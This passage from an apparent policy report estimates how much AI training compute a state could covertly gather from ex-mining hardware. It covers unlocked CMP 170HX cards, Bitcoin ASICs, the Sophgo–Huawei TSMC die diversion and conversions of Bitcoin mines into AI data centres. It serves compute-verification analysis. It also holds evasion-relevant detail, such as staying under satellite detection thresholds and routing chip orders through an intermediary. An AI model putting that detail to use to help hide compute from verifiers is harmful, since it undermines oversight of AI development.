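In November the hardware researcher Kate Land went further by permanently modifying the chip. Nine of the ten cards Land examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory, and the tenth had 64 (Ernicke, *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*). Leong (2026) reports in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* that the modification also brings the number of active processor blocks to between 120 and 126, more than on an A100. It takes one to 48 hours of repeated attempts per card, and a mistake can ruin the chip.

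| | As sold | Software unlock | Hardware modification | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | usually 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Active processor blocks | 70 | 70 | 120–126 | 108 |
| 16-bit speed without matrix circuits (trillion FLOP/s) | about 50 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |
| 16-bit speed in PyTorch (trillion FLOP/s) | 6.3 | 163 | no figure | 312 (rated, not measured) |

Headlines that called the modified card faster than an A100 are based on the benchmark in the third row. Popular AI (2026) notes in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* that this benchmark does not test the matrix circuits, which perform most of the computation in training.

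Tom's Hardware describes the 170HX as made from chips that were not good enough for the A100. Land's results suggest that many of the disabled parts worked properly, though ten cards are a small sample. Ernicke notes that manufacturers also disable working parts so that a cheap product doesn't compete with an expensive one, and that the tests cannot show why parts of a given card were disabled.

The unlock does not extend to the millions of gaming cards that mined Ethereum. An ordinary 8-gigabyte card has no hidden memory to release.

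### The link remains slow

The unlocked card computes much faster, but its link is just as slow. Some owners have improved the link by altering the board. Full A100 connections would take further work on hardware and software, according to Popular AI.

In the forum tests, the eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. They generated 30 tokens per second when each card held a few complete layers and passed its results to the next. The tester also split every layer across all eight cards, which requires them to combine results many times per token. Generation fell to 3.4 tokens per second, partly because of a software fault, and prompt processing was up to four times slower.

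Xing, the forum users and Land only ran models that were already trained. In training, the cards would also have to exchange gradients. Suppose eight unlocked cards each train a copy of the same model at 40% of their measured speed. To keep the exchange to a tenth of the total time, they would need about 2.7 million tokens per step, compared with a million for eight RTX 3080s. A batch of 2.7 million tokens is still usable for a model of a few billion parameters, but each additional server would increase the batch size needed.

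A larger model would have to be spread over several cards. The training state of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 140 cards as sold but fits on 18 unlocked ones. If each card holds a few layers, it passes about 16 kilobytes per token to the next, which even the slow link can easily handle. But 18 cards would process only about 2,800 tokens per second, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would take 16 years.

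If communication between groups took no time, a covert program would need more than 60 such groups, or about 1,150 cards, to finish in three months. But the groups would spend about 16 seconds adding up gradients after every step. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each step would include only 22 seconds of useful work, so the run would take closer to five months. These estimates assume that nothing breaks and that the software works on such an unusual machine. They suggest that the link would slow a training run of this size but not prevent it.

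### How many cards exist

NVIDIA never published unit sales, so Xing estimated them from the $550 million in CMP revenue that the company disclosed for its fiscal year 2022, which ended in January 2022. He split the revenue among the five models in three different ways, then divided each model's share by its street price. For example, if the 170HX brought in 15% of the revenue at $4,500 a card, NVIDIA sold about 18,000 of them. The three splits give estimates of 460,000 to 640,000 CMP cards in total, including 12,000 to 37,000 of the 170HX.

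The method is weak because the shares are guesses and the prices are what buyers paid during a shortage. NVIDIA presumably received less than that per card, which would make the true numbers higher. Xing also thinks his totals are too low, since they leave out other years and the mining cards that NVIDIA sold under different names from 2017.

The top figure for the 170HX, 37,000 cards, looks too high. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB* dates the launch to 1 September 2021, so the card was on sale only in the last two quarters of that fiscal year, when all CMP products together earned $129 million. At a street price of $4,500, 37,000 cards would have brought in $165 million. The most NVIDIA could have sold at that price is about 29,000 cards, or twice as many if it received only half the street price. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands.

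As sold, Xing's 12,000 to 37,000 cards would have given a covert program the equivalent of 80 to 230 H100s in PyTorch. With the software unlock, they would provide the equivalent of 2,000 to 6,000. A verifier who relied on the cards' 2025 performance would have underestimated them by a factor of 26. Even so, if a state obtained every card and ran them all for 90 days at 40% of their measured speed, they would perform at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The cards would draw 3 to 9 megawatts, excluding servers and cooling, so the whole stock could stay near or below the 10-megawatt threshold for detection by satellite.

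The rest of the CMP line adds less computing power than its listed speeds would indicate. At the 16-bit speeds Xing lists, all five models together would come to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the 170HX as sold reached only an eighth of its listed speed in PyTorch, and the other models lack its memory bandwidth and hidden memory.

The 170HX has become much more expensive since the unlock became public. Forum users remember paying $150 to $200 before then. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reported the initial rise, and by November Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* listed the card at $2,500, compared with $20,000 for an A100. Some Alibaba sellers told customers to pay double or cancel their orders. If hobbyists can raise the price this much, a state buying thousands of cards on the open market would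 probably raise it further, and a verifier could notice. Price changes would not reveal cards that a state already held.

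## Bitcoin mining machines and the companies that design their chips

Hobbyists could unlock the CMP 170HX because NVIDIA had made it from an AI chip and switched parts of it off. Bitcoin machines contain no such hidden hardware, although people often confuse them with graphics cards. In *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, a *Fortune* profile of Keel's chief executive, Ben Gagnon, Tully (2026) refers to the company's "giant racks of GPUs that generated Bitcoin". Those racks would have held ASICs, since GPUs stopped being competitive at Bitcoin mining in about 2013. The mix-up may come from Gagnon's having once mined Ethereum, presumably on graphics cards. Anyone who took the phrase literally would think that Keel had a large stock of AI chips to reuse.

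### Inside a Bitcoin chip

For each attempt at Bitcoin's proof of work, the chip hashes the 80-byte block header with SHA-256 and then hashes the result again. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, so the padded header fills two. The first block does not contain the nonce, so the chip needs to hash it only once per job. Each new nonce then takes two passes, one over the second block and one over the resulting hash.

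A pass starts with eight 32-bit numbers, called *a* to *h*, and puts them through 64 rounds. Each round computes two sums:

T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Here Σ0 and Σ1 each combine three rotated copies of a number, while Ch and Maj are bit-by-bit logical choices among three numbers. K is a different constant in each round, and W is derived from the data. Every number then moves one place along, T1 + T2 becomes the new *a*, and T1 is added to the number that becomes the new *e*. All sums keep only their lowest 32 bits.

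A mining chip implements these rounds in hardware, typically with a separate circuit for each, so that a new nonce can enter every clock cycle while earlier ones are still moving through. The chip needs hardly any memory beyond what holds the few intermediate values at each stage.

The Antminer S21, a common machine from Bitmain, makes about 200 trillion tries per second and draws 3,500 watts. Each pass takes about 600 additions (seven per round, plus those that prepare W and finish the pass), and each try takes two passes, or about 1,200 additions. The machine performs about 240 quadrillion additions per second, over 240 times as many operations as an H100 at 16 bits. None are floating-point operations, and the owner cannot rearrange them.

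| | Antminer S21 | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3,500 W | 700 W |
| Operations per second | 240 quadrillion integer additions, in a fixed order | 989 trillion FLOP at 16 bits, in any order a program requires |
| Memory for a model | None | 80 GB |
| Output | Nonces that give a small enough hash | Any result the program computes |
| FLOP/s available for training | 0 | 989 trillion |

Additions and logical operations are in principle enough to build a multiplier and everything else that training needs, but an engineer would have to connect them differently, and the connections in a finished chip are permanent. Choosing the chip's input carefully does not help, because SHA-256 scrambles it so thoroughly that the hash has no usable relation to a product or sum of the input numbers.

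The output is another obstacle. The chip discards nearly every hash it computes and reports only the nonces whose hashes fall below a threshold. TheEnergyMag (2025), a trade publication on energy and mining, gives the formula that links the network's speed to the rarity of a winning nonce:

hash rate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average time between blocks

The average number of tries per block is therefore the hash rate multiplied by the time between blocks. Bitcoin's hash rate averaged 957 quintillion hashes per second (957 EH/s) in the second quarter of 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026). At ten minutes per block, that is 5.7 × 10²³ tries, which would take a single S21 about 91 years on average.

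Miners therefore join pools, which divide the rewards and accept results that are much easier to find, called shares, as evidence of work. If an S21's chips reported every hash that begins with 32 zero bits, or one in 4.3 billion, the machine would produce about 47,000 nonces of 4 bytes each per second, which is less than 0.2 megabytes per second. The slow link of the CMP 170HX carries about 5,000 times as much.

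The S21 has one programmable part, a control board with a small processor that runs Linux. The board fetches work from the mining pool, sends it to the mining chips and adjusts the fans. Such a processor might reach 40 billion FLOP/s, so it would take about 25,000 control boards to match one H100.

### An attempt to use the chips for machine learning

At least one group has tried to use these machines for something other than hashing. In *Toward Thermodynamic Reservoir Computing*, Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman (2026) accept that a mining ASIC cannot run other programs and propose using the timing of its outputs instead.

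The idea comes from reservoir computing. An experimenter feeds a signal into a physical system with complicated behavior, measures the response, and trains a simple formula to extract an answer from the measurements. Training adjusts only the formula, not the physical system. A pond could serve as a reservoir if an observer could tell from its ripples which stones had fallen in, and in what order.

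*Speaking to Silicon* (Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman, 2026) reports a test on mining hardware. The researchers encoded each input in a field of the mining job, sent the machine one job at a time, and recorded the delay before it returned a share. An ordinary computer then fitted a linear formula to the delays. The task, NARMA-10, is to predict the next value of a series that depends on its own last ten values and a random input. An error of 1.0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

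The mining machine achieved an error of 0.8661, which corresponds to explaining about a quarter of the variation in the series. This is a poor result for the task, since a linear formula applied directly to the recent inputs, without the machine, can reduce the error to about 0.4.

It is also unclear how much of the signal came from the chips. Angulo de Lafuente and colleagues listed other possible sources of timing patterns, including network buffering, the computer's scheduling and delays at the pool. They later got the same result on two machines, but one was losing 15% of its data packets over Wi-Fi, so the network's effect was not negligible.

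*Speaking to Silicon* also includes computer-checked proofs of general facts, for example that if a predictor beats the best constant guess, the two quantities involved cannot be independent. The proofs are correct, but Angulo de Lafuente and colleagues say they have not formalized the NARMA-10 experiment, so the proofs do not show how well a mining chip works as a reservoir.

Even a much better result would not help a covert program. One series of measurements on an Antminer S9, which has 189 chips, collected at least 10,000 timings in each five-minute window, or about 33 per second. All the learning took place on an ordinary computer, in a single linear layer. Nothing in the experiment suggests a way to train a language model, which has many layers.

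### What happens to the unplugged machines

Bitcoin miners are unplugging ASICs in large numbers. TheEnergyMag estimates that the hash rate of the publicly traded miners it tracks fell from 368.3 EH/s in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 319.0 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026. Three weeks after that estimate, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) put the decline over the first half of the year at 56 EH/s, or 15%.

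These net figures understate how much capacity companies unplugged. Bitdeer, which designs and builds its own mining machines, expanded by 44% over the same period. Without Bitdeer, the August figures show a fall of 21%. Keel shut down all its US mines to make room for data centers. Cango, which had reached 50 EH/s in 2025, retired inefficient machines, leased out some of its hash rate and moved other capacity to cheaper regions.

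Valuing the machines unplugged in the first half of 2026 at $1.5 billion implies a price of about $27 per TH/s, which makes sense only as a rough guide to what miners originally paid. Current prices are far lower. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Slashes Bitcoin ASIC Prices as Weak Hashprice Pressures Hardware Market* (2025) describes a bundle of water-cooled machines that Bitmain offered in December 2025 at roughly $4 per TH/s. Compass Mining's *Antminer S21* marketplace page listed used S21s in mid-2026 at $700 to $749, or $3.59 to $3.84 per TH/s. At those prices, the 56 EH/s of unplugged hardware would sell for between $200 million and $225 million, and selling so many machines at once would probably push prices down further.

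Some machines are resold. D-Central, a hardware vendor that caters to home miners, expects many used ASICs to come up for sale and calls this a buying opportunity, though it has an interest in selling them. But the part of the Bitcoin network outside TheEnergyMag's group also shrank, by about 9% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so any used machines installed there must have replaced others or failed to make up for those that stopped. The rest are idle, and some owners have written down their value or shortened the period over which they depreciate them.

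This hardware adds almost nothing to the world's AI computing power. If all 56 EH/s had come from S21s, that would be 280,000 machines, and their control boards together would be about as fast as 11 H100s. Older models are slower, so the real number of machines is probably higher, but even three times as many control boards would match only a few dozen H100s.

The electricity matters much more. Those 280,000 S21s would draw 980 megawatts, and older machines would draw more for the same hash rate. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10,000 H100-equivalents to 10 megawatts, that is enough power for nearly a million H100-equivalents. Some miners are unplugging simply because mining pays badly, so not all of this power is going to AI, but TheEnergyMag says that much of it is. Miners are switching because AI pays more. By TheEnergyMag's figures, an S21 Pro, a more efficient version of the S21,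 earned about $113 per megawatt-hour in September 2026, while the typical miner that rented out powered space for AI received about $175.

### What the chip designers can offer

Companies that make mining ASICs have engineers who can design chips for advanced manufacturing processes, and they have accounts with foundries, the factories that make other companies' chips. An AI chip project needs both. TSMC made Bitmain's chip for the Antminer S9 on a 16-nanometer process, and a later Bitmain chip, the BM1366, uses a 5-nanometer process. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more circuitry into the same area. Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of China's main AI chips, was built on a 7-nanometer process, which is older than the BM1366's.

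Only some of the engineering skills used to design mining chips carry over to AI chips. A mining chip consists of one small circuit copied many times. Making that circuit use as little power as possible takes great care, but an AI chip also needs matrix multipliers, large memories, fast connections to other chips, and software that lets researchers use it.

Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines, has been trying to make AI chips since 2017, when it launched the BM1680 under the Sophon brand. That chip ran at about 2 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, far below NVIDIA's best chips of the time. Canaan, another Chinese maker of mining machines, sold small AI chips for devices such as cameras, but announced in 2025 that it would close that business. Bitdeer designs its own mining chips but runs its AI cloud on GPUs. In the second quarter of 2026, the cloud service brought in $14 million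 in revenue, compared with $197 million from Bitdeer's mining-related activities. TheEnergyMag reports that the service's costs exceeded its revenue.

Mining companies have not shown that they can design a competitive chip for training large models, but the case of Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate, suggests that they do have access to foundries.

### Sophgo and the Huawei dies

Micree Zhan, Bitmain's co-founder and chair, founded Sophgo in 2019. Data Center Dynamics, citing a report in The Information, says that Zhan indirectly owns more than 20% of Sophgo. The company took over the Sophon line of AI chips and also sells general-purpose processors. Like Bitmain, it was a TSMC customer.

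In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named in it. In 2020, it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology, so TSMC needed a US license to make AI chips for Huawei.

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies*, TSMC confirmed that the die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered, stopped shipping to Sophgo, and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. In November the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips, according to a Reuters report carried by the trade journal AJOT.

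Sophgo denied any part in it, saying that it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and that the American investigation had nothing to do with the company. The denial is hard to reconcile with the matching dies, but the match does not show how they reached Huawei. A later buyer could have passed them on, though Sophgo would then have had to sell a very large number of AI dies without knowing where they were going.

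On 16 January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers 16 entities, 14 in China and 2 in Singapore. The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) counts 27, apparently including a separate batch announced at the same time. According to Taiwan News, the government listed the companies because they might help China's military through chip development or AI research, or posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. In that summary, the government did not accuse Sophgo of having supplied Huawei. Tom's Hardware goes further and says that Sophgo ordered dies that Huawei had designed.

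If that is right, Huawei needed Sophgo as a customer whose orders TSMC would accept, not for its engineers. No public evidence shows that Bitmain took part. Its documented connection to the case is Zhan's stake in Sophgo and role in both companies.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government sources put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million. An Ascend 910B is rated at roughly 320 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so two million dies would provide about 650,000 H100-equivalents and three million about 970,000. Some dies fail during assembly, and each working chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had to get elsewhere. Still, the lower figure exceeds the highest estimate for all of Ethereum's graphics cards, 570,000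 H100-equivalents, and the Ascend chips were designed for training.

Dies delivered before the shipments stopped could still be used. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in samples of the Ascend 910C, a newer processor that combines two of them. Reuters had reported in April that the US investigation could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since published guidance in which it presumes that the 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of export controls. Anyone who buys, sells or uses one of these chips without permission may be breaking American law, even outside the United States.

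Along with the Entity List additions, the United States tightened the checks at foundries through a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). Foundries now have to presume that a chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless its designer has approval or a trusted company confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, initially 30 billion. A Bitcoin chip is far below that limit. Its layout is also easy to recognize because it repeats the same hashing circuit across the die and has no connections for high-bandwidth memory. A foundry has the full layout of every chip it makes, so an inspector with access to those files could tell a genuine order for mining chips from one for AI chips.

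The Sophgo case shows a risk for any plan to track new chips from the factory onward. Although TSMC knew what it was making, it apparently did not know who the chips were for. TechInsights discovered the problem only because it could obtain a finished Huawei processor. A covert program would keep its processors off the market, so the verifier would have to detect the order at the foundry.

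## Core Scientific and CoreWeave: rebuilding mines as AI data centers

A state that obtained AI chips would still need a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, which Bitcoin mines already have. Since 2024, Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner, has been rebuilding its sites to house chips for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that started out mining Ethereum. The two companies' filings give dates, capacities and some of the costs.

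### From Ethereum to rented data centers

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a mining firm called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, it took its present name and started renting out its GPUs for other kinds of computing. It was a customer of Core Scientific, which housed thousands of its GPUs between 2019 and 2022.

Mining still supplied $9.7 million of CoreWeave's $15.8 million revenue in 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). The Merge ended that income, but revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Old mining cards could not have supported that growth, so CoreWeave bought NVIDIA's data-center chips, largely with borrowed money. By the end of 2024, it had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, Fortune reports. It then had 360 megawatts (MW) of power in use and contracts for about 1,300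 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025).

Core Scientific held contracts for 1,200 MW of power but had little money. Bitcoin's price fell in 2022 while electricity prices rose, and the company filed for bankruptcy that December. It emerged in January 2024 and signed its first AI contract with CoreWeave within weeks.

Under these contracts, Core Scientific supplies the building, power and cooling, and CoreWeave installs and runs its own machines, an arrangement known as colocation. The largest site is in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), a profile that draws on filings and satellite images, names OpenAI as the likely user of the chips there. The owner of such a building could tell a verifier little about what the site was computing, because it can measure each customer's electricity use but does not control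 the hardware, software or data.

### The contracts

| Date | Capacity for computers | Delivery date in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| February or March 2024 | 16 MW at Austin, Texas | Delivered more than 30 days early |
| 3 June 2024 | 200 MW at several sites | First half of 2025 |
| 25 June 2024 | 70 MW | Second half of 2025 |
| August 2024 | 112 MW | Not listed here |
| October 2024 | about 120 MW | Not listed here |
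| February 2025 | about 70 MW more at Denton | Not listed here |

The total is about 590 MW at six sites, for which Core Scientific (2025) expected $10.2 billion over 12 years.

The early delivery at Austin is weak evidence of how fast companies can convert mines. Tully describes Austin as a mining facility, but Core Scientific called it a new data center at the time, and the site's 20 MW grid supply is the smallest in the company's portfolio.

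CoreWeave agreed to pay for the building work and recover part of the cost through lower hosting fees. For the 200 MW contract, it would recover an estimated $300 million, with the discount limited to half of each month's bill. At the expected $290 million a year in fees, the discount could not exceed about $12 million a month, so repayment would take at least two years. Core Scientific agreed to similar terms for the next 70 MW, with a $105 million credit. Both credits equal $1.5 million per megawatt, but they cover only Core Scientific's share of the building cost, and the full cost is several times higher.

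The arrangement let Core Scientific, which had recently emerged from bankruptcy, rebuild its sites with money from its customer, CoreWeave. In the last quarter of 2025, CoreWeave funded $226.2 million of Core Scientific's $279.2 million in capital spending.

### Denton runs late

Construction at Denton started in November 2024, and the first 8 MW went into service at the end of May 2025. Core Scientific planned to add another 40 MW by the end of June. Epoch AI counted only 67 MW in paid use at the site at the end of December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that rain and wind had kept contractors from pouring concrete for about two months that summer, and design changes caused further delay.

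The other sites did not make up for it. In March 2026, nine months after the deadline for the first 200 MW, Core Scientific had power running to about 350 MW of capacity but was billing for just under 200, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company decided to report only the billed figure from then on. (A verifier would want both numbers, because a hall with power but no paying customer can already run computers.)

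In July 2025, while Denton was behind schedule, CoreWeave offered to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, paying in stock then worth about $9 billion. CoreWeave estimated that the purchase would save it more than $10 billion in future rent. Several large Core Scientific shareholders considered the price too low, and shareholders rejected the offer on 30 October. The work for CoreWeave continued after the cancellation, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025).

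Deliveries sped up in 2026. Denton reached 131 MW by March and 262 MW by early July, when satellite images showed no further construction. Core Scientific was billing for 437 MW across all its sites in mid-July and 485 MW in the third quarter, when it earned $215.4 million from colocation, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). In March, Core Scientific (2026) expected to complete the full 590 MW by early 2027.

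Mining is now a sideline that loses money for Core Scientific. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific (2026) reported spending $33.7 million on mining for itself and earning $21.5 million from it. The company had explained in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to the US securities regulator, that it mines during conversions only to meet its existing power commitments and a few hosting contracts. Many utilities now charge large customers for a minimum amount of electricity whether they use it or not, so running old machines at a loss can be cheaper than switching them off. A mine that seems to have no commercial reason to operate may therefore have an innocent explanation, and mining machines and AI chips can share a site for a year or more.

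### What stays and what goes

A typical mine is a warehouse or a row of metal sheds, with thousands of ASICs on shelves, fans in the walls and an ordinary internet connection. Little of the site is useful for AI apart from its power supply.

| Part of the site | In a conversion | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | Kept, sometimes enlarged | Yes, but it looks the same before and after |
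| Land and permits | Mostly kept; new buildings and generators may need new permits | Through public records |
| Site transformers | Partly kept | Yes, if the operator adds more |
| Building | Sealed and strengthened, or replaced | Yes, if new; hardly, if the work is indoors |
| Cooling | Replaced | Usually, because chillers or coolers stand outside |
| Backup power | Added | Generators yes, batteries often not |
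| Power lines to the racks | Replaced | No |
| Fiber and internal network | Added | Only while crews lay cable |
| Mining ASICs | Removed | Only while trucks take them away |

A mine's most valuable assets are its power contract and its substation, which lowers high-voltage electricity for use on the site. But some of Core Scientific's contracted power is interruptible, meaning the utility may cut it off when the grid is short. Training runs tolerate such cuts much less well than mining does, so the converted sites have backup generators. Core Scientific warns that these may not be enough for a long or large interruption.

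The wiring inside the site also has to change. Racks in ordinary data centers draw 5 to 15 kilowatts each, according to Core Scientific, but AI racks increasingly need more than 100. A mine could spread 100 kilowatts across about 28 Antminer S21s along a wall, while an AI data center has to deliver that power to a single cabinet, with batteries to keep it running until the generators start.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which air cannot easily carry away. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and its coolant can warm by 15°C. A cubic meter of air then absorbs about 18 kilojoules, so the rack would need nearly 7 cubic meters of air per second. A liter of water absorbs about 63 kilojoules, so 2 liters per second would be enough. The newest AI racks therefore have pipes that carry water to the chips. The water passes its heat to a second circuit, which ends at chillers or large fan-cooled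 radiators outside the building.

Liquid-cooled racks often weigh well over a metric ton each, so they need a strong, level floor. The hall also has to keep out the dust and damp that blow through a mine. Builders may find it easier to put up a new building than to bring a mining shed up to this standard. Core Scientific did some of both at Denton. The state's construction register lists plans to convert existing mining buildings and to build around the old mine.

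The operator also has to replace the mine's modest internet connection. An AI site needs fast fiber to the outside world, preferably along two separate routes, and a far faster network between the chips. Installing and testing that internal network accounts for part of the delay between a hall getting power and its customer starting to pay.

Epoch AI could follow much of the work at Denton from satellite images alone. Images from February 2026 showed four buildings still under construction, as well as cooling and power equipment beside a new data hall. The next expansion will be harder to see because it converts an existing 27,678-square-foot building into a data hall. Epoch AI learned of it from the state register, which lists the budget and planned dates. In a country without such a register, a verifier would have to rely on the equipment outside the building or on an inspection.

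### How many chips fit

A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Take a mine with a 100 MW grid connection and suppose that, after conversion, it has a PUE of 1.25:

100 MW ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW for computers

An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself, but its share of the server, the network and the storage brings the total to about 1.3 kilowatts:

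80,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW = about 61,500 H100s

Core Scientific's own conversions leave less power for customers than PUE alone would suggest. For its 70 MW contract of June 2024, the company planned to modify 100 MW of mining infrastructure, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Expands AI Hosting at Core Scientific to 270MW* (2024). At the end of 2025, the company as a whole had 1,426 MW of grid capacity and could lease 920 MW of it to customers, or about 65 MW out of every 100. The likely reason is that PUE describes typical use, while a landlord has to guarantee power on the hottest day of the year and with some equipment out of service. With 65 to 70 MW, the site would hold between 50,000 and 54,000 H100s.

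A state could accept a smaller safety margin than a commercial landlord, so 61,500 is a reasonable upper estimate for the number of H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a third of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that the 262 MW at Denton, a former Bitcoin mine, supplies B200s with the combined speed of 253,000 H100s, which implies about 111,000 B200s. A training run using all of them at the same 40% of peak speed could match the computation used to train Grok 4, one of the largest known runs, in about 58 days.

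None of those chips came from the mine. Even all the unlocked CMP 170HX cards together would equal at most a tenth of the H100s in the 100 MW example. A covert program that took over a mine would still have to obtain tens of thousands of modern AI chips, so the conversion would add to its computing power only if the verifier had already lost track of those chips or never counted them.

### Cost and time

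Estimates of the cost differ mainly in what they include.

| | Cost per megawatt for computers |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave's credit for work on Core Scientific's infrastructure, 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Fitting out an existing building at Denton | $5.5 million |
| Equipment and materials for Keel's site in Washington State | $7.1 million |
| A typical new data center without chips | roughly $10 million or more |
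| Denton as a whole, with chips | $38 million |

The best available estimate of the cost of converting an existing building is $5.5 million per megawatt. It comes from the expansion that Epoch AI found in the Texas register, which has a budget of $110 million and should add about 20 MW. That budget covers interior work, so it may leave out some of the power and cooling equipment in the yard. If it is complete, conversion costs about half as much per megawatt as building new.

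The saving on construction matters less when the cost of chips is included. Epoch AI estimates Denton's capital cost at $9.9 billion for 262 MW. Even at $5.5 million per megawatt for the whole site, construction would have been about 15% of that total. A state that could afford the chips would therefore be unlikely to base its decision to use a mine on construction costs.

Conversion also saved little building time at Denton. The site took 20 months from the start of construction to reach 262 MW. Core Scientific says a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months, or longer, from site selection to power-on. That range excludes the wait for a grid connection. Denton already had one, but the wait can add several years where many large customers want power at once.

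Smaller stages of a conversion can be finished faster. The first 8 MW at Denton took seven months, and the fit-out of the existing building should take nine, from September 2026 to May 2027. These figures are a better guide to a small covert site than the 20 months for the whole campus. Eight megawatts would power about 6,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each.

Part of the rebuilding time is spent waiting for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems, which can take 12 to 18 months or more to arrive. Skilled electricians are also scarce. Core Scientific expects these shortages to matter increasingly relative to the shortage of power. The long waits are useful to a verifier because companies have to order chillers and generators, which a Bitcoin mine has little use for, long before the AI chips arrive.

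### Keel in Washington State and HIVE in Boden

Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian miner Bitfarms, had decided in late 2023 that the company's power supplies were worth more than its Bitcoin machines. He told Tully that Core Scientific's first contract, the Austin deal, showed him who would pay for that power. Gagnon became chief executive in July 2024, and in April 2026 the company moved its legal home to the United States and renamed itself Keel Infrastructure.

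Gagnon proposed demolishing the mines, selling the machines and building new plants on the same land. In November 2025, Bitfarms announced a $128 million contract covering the equipment and building materials for an 18 MW AI site in Washington State, with liquid cooling for NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It planned to finish the site in December 2026. The contract works out to $7.1 million per megawatt, somewhat more than the fit-out at Denton, as expected if less of the old site is kept.

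The 18 MW site is small by AI industry standards, but it could power about 14,000 H100s, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. If an agreement required monitoring of only the largest miners, it would miss conversions of this size.

Earlier in his career, Gagnon ran an Ethereum mine in his girlfriend's parents' home in Taipei, which used ten times as much electricity as a typical household. The police noticed the unusual load, wrongly suspected that someone was growing marijuana there, and raided the house almost every week.

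In 2023, HIVE replaced its last Ethereum cards with Bitcoin ASICs at Boden, in northern Sweden. Such a swap needs little rebuilding because both kinds of machine tolerate the same crude conditions. HIVE instead chose data centers in Stockholm and Montreal for its first AI servers.

HIVE has since chosen Boden for an AI conversion too. The cold climate will help, since outside air can cool the water for most of the year without chillers, but the site still needs the sealed halls, backup power and fast network that a mine lacks. HIVE put its first AI servers in Stockholm, which suggests that Boden's power supply and cold climate were not enough. In Keel's case, the buildings are the least useful part of the old mine.

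### Sites that Core Scientific left out

In June 2024 Core Scientific considered about 700 MW of its 1,200 MW of contracted power fit for AI, enough for nearly 500 MW of computers. It chose this capacity based on distance from major cities and fiber lines. The company planned to keep mining Bitcoin with the remaining 500 MW and to move some of its mining machines there from the sites it was converting.

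Less than two years later, Core Scientific announced that it would convert all of its capacity to AI data centers within three years. At the end of 2025, its portfolio included 300 MW at Pecos, in the West Texas desert, and 100 MW at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Demand for power had grown enough to make it worth laying fiber to places that had looked too remote.

When mine owners call a conversion impractical, they often mean that it isn't worth doing at current prices, so a verifier should be wary of ruling out mines because their owners have judged them unsuitable. Customers who use a finished model want quick answers, which favors sites near cities, but a model can be trained far from its users. A state training in secret would care about distance only to the extent that it made fiber, staff and spare parts harder to get.

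### The industry in late 2026

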